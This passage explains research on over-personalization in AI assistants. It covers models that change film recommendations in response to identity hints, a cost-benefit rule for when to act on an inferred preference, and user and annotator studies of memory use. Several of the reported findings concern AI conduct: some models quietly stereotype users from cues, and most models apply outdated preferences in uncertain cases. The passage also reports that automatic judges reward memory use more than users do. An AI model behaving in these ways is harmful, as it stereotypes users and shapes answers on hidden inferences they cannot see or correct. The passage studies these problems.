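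GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched conversations. In one version, each of the user's five messages contained a hint about the user's identity, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, the phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games. The neutral version covered the same topics without the hints. Neither version stated the user's identity. Both ended by asking for five films, and the researchers compared the films' plots and counted how many fitted a list of associations with the hinted group.

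In each of the five models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, four to seven of the nine identities significantly changed the recommendations. Hints that the user was Black or a child did so in all five models, while hints that the user was white did so in none. This may be partly because the models' default recommendations already resemble those for white users.

To find where the effect arose, Yan and colleagues ran the neutral conversation but replaced one layer's activity at the last token of the prompt with the activity from the version with hints. If this moved the next-word probabilities towards those in the version with hints, the layer contributed to the effect. In the ten most influential layers for each model and identity, the size of the difference in activity between the two versions predicted how much the recommendations changed. The correlation reached 0.87 for hints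 that the user was Asian in Llama 3 8B, and ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models for hints that the user was Black.

The researchers could also weaken the effect by altering the activity associated with a hint. At its highest strength, this method changed Qwen3-8B's recommendations up to nine times as much as a prompt telling it to ignore demographics. With Mistral 7B, the prompt sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. But at that strength, the method reverses the relevant component and makes it four times as large rather than just removing it, and this could introduce a new bias. Suppressing the influence of race sometimes also suppressed that of age.

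The experiment doesn't prove that the models classified the users by race. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa might get films about Black families because the subject came up, just as someone who mentions sailing might get films about the sea. Some adjustments are desirable, such as recommending suitable films to a child. But users can't tell which of their remarks influenced the list, so they have no way to object.

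### How sure should an assistant be?

An assistant can compare the likely value of using a preference with that of a generic answer. Let *p* be the probability that the preference suits this request, *g* the gain over a generic answer if it does, and *h* the harm if it doesn't. Using the preference is better on average when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which means that

*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*)

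The probability *p* depends on more than whether the user has the preference. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that a user likes short answers, and thinks there is a 60% chance that this applies to the present question. Then *p* is 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57. Let the gain be 1, and let a clarifying question cost 0.2. If the user says yes, the assistant gives the short answer, and otherwise it gives the generic one. Asking is then worth 0.57 − 0.2 = 0.37. The harm of a wrong guess might be 0.25 for a film summary but 4 for a question about medicines:

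| | Film summary | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed to act rather than stay generic | 20% | 80% |
| Expected value of acting | 0.46 | −1.15 |
| Expected value of asking first | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Value of a generic answer | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant is equally confident in both cases that the user prefers short answers, it should summarize a film briefly without asking, but should ask before shortening advice about medicines. If the penalty for asking were greater than 0.57, for example because the user was in an emergency, it should give the generic answer about medicines instead.

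This calculation assumes the user answers the question correctly. A user who agrees to a short answer may not know which warnings it would leave out, so the assistant should still include the essential ones. Guessing a user's identity can stereotype them, and the gain is usually small because the assistant can ask what films they like without guessing their race.

People's choices roughly follow this reasoning. Dey and colleagues showed annotators 500 conversations and several possible replies to each. When the user had stated a preference and nothing contradicted it, 90% of the annotators' choices were replies that simply used it. When it was uncertain whether the preference still held, this fell to 8.5%, and most choices were split between asking for missing information (27%), checking whether the old preference still held (28%) and offering several options (27%). But 59% of the models'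 replies to uncertain cases simply used the old preference as their main strategy.

Annotators judging invented conversations don't have to live with the answers, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides evidence from people who used their own questions and memories. It compared answers written with and without the memories, using three different instructions:

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
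|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use them where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use them whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

The 87 participants judged only pairs in which memory had made a substantial difference, so the figures don't measure how often memory helps with questions in general. The figures also combine models whose results differed. With the middle instruction, participants favoured memory in answers from Claude Opus 5 (48% to 37%) but not in those from Gemini 3.1 Pro (31% to 60%).

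Automatic judges chose answers with memory more often than users did. In pairs where users had a clear preference, users chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 and 81% for a reward model called Skywork. Training assistants to score well with such judges may therefore make over-personalization worse.

### Letting users see and correct the inference

Users can often correct an inference more reliably than a model can, because only they know whether "prefers short answers" is true and whether it extends to medical questions. A useful profile would show where the assistant will apply each preference and which remarks it came from. An entry such as "short answers, except about health" would prevent the error described at the start of this section. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* recommends explicit control over memory partly because users may not have agreed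 to let a company store or reveal their information, even when a system correctly predicts what they will like.

Few users will check a long profile regularly, so the assistant could show an inference when it affects a reply. A note such as "I kept this short because you usually prefer that" takes a second to read and lets the user correct the inference. However, a note under every reply would be tiresome, and one in a message to someone else could reveal something private.

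Correcting the profile may not be enough. When Dey and colleagues gave models an accurate history of the user's preferences, the models' choice of strategy hardly improved. An assistant may therefore have accurate information about a preference and still apply it in the wrong place. Combining an editable profile with a separate decision about each entry, as in the experiment by Jang and colleagues, would let users check both what the assistant has inferred about them and how it would use each inference. Influences like those Yan and colleagues found are harder to expose because they arise during the conversation and may never appear in a profile.
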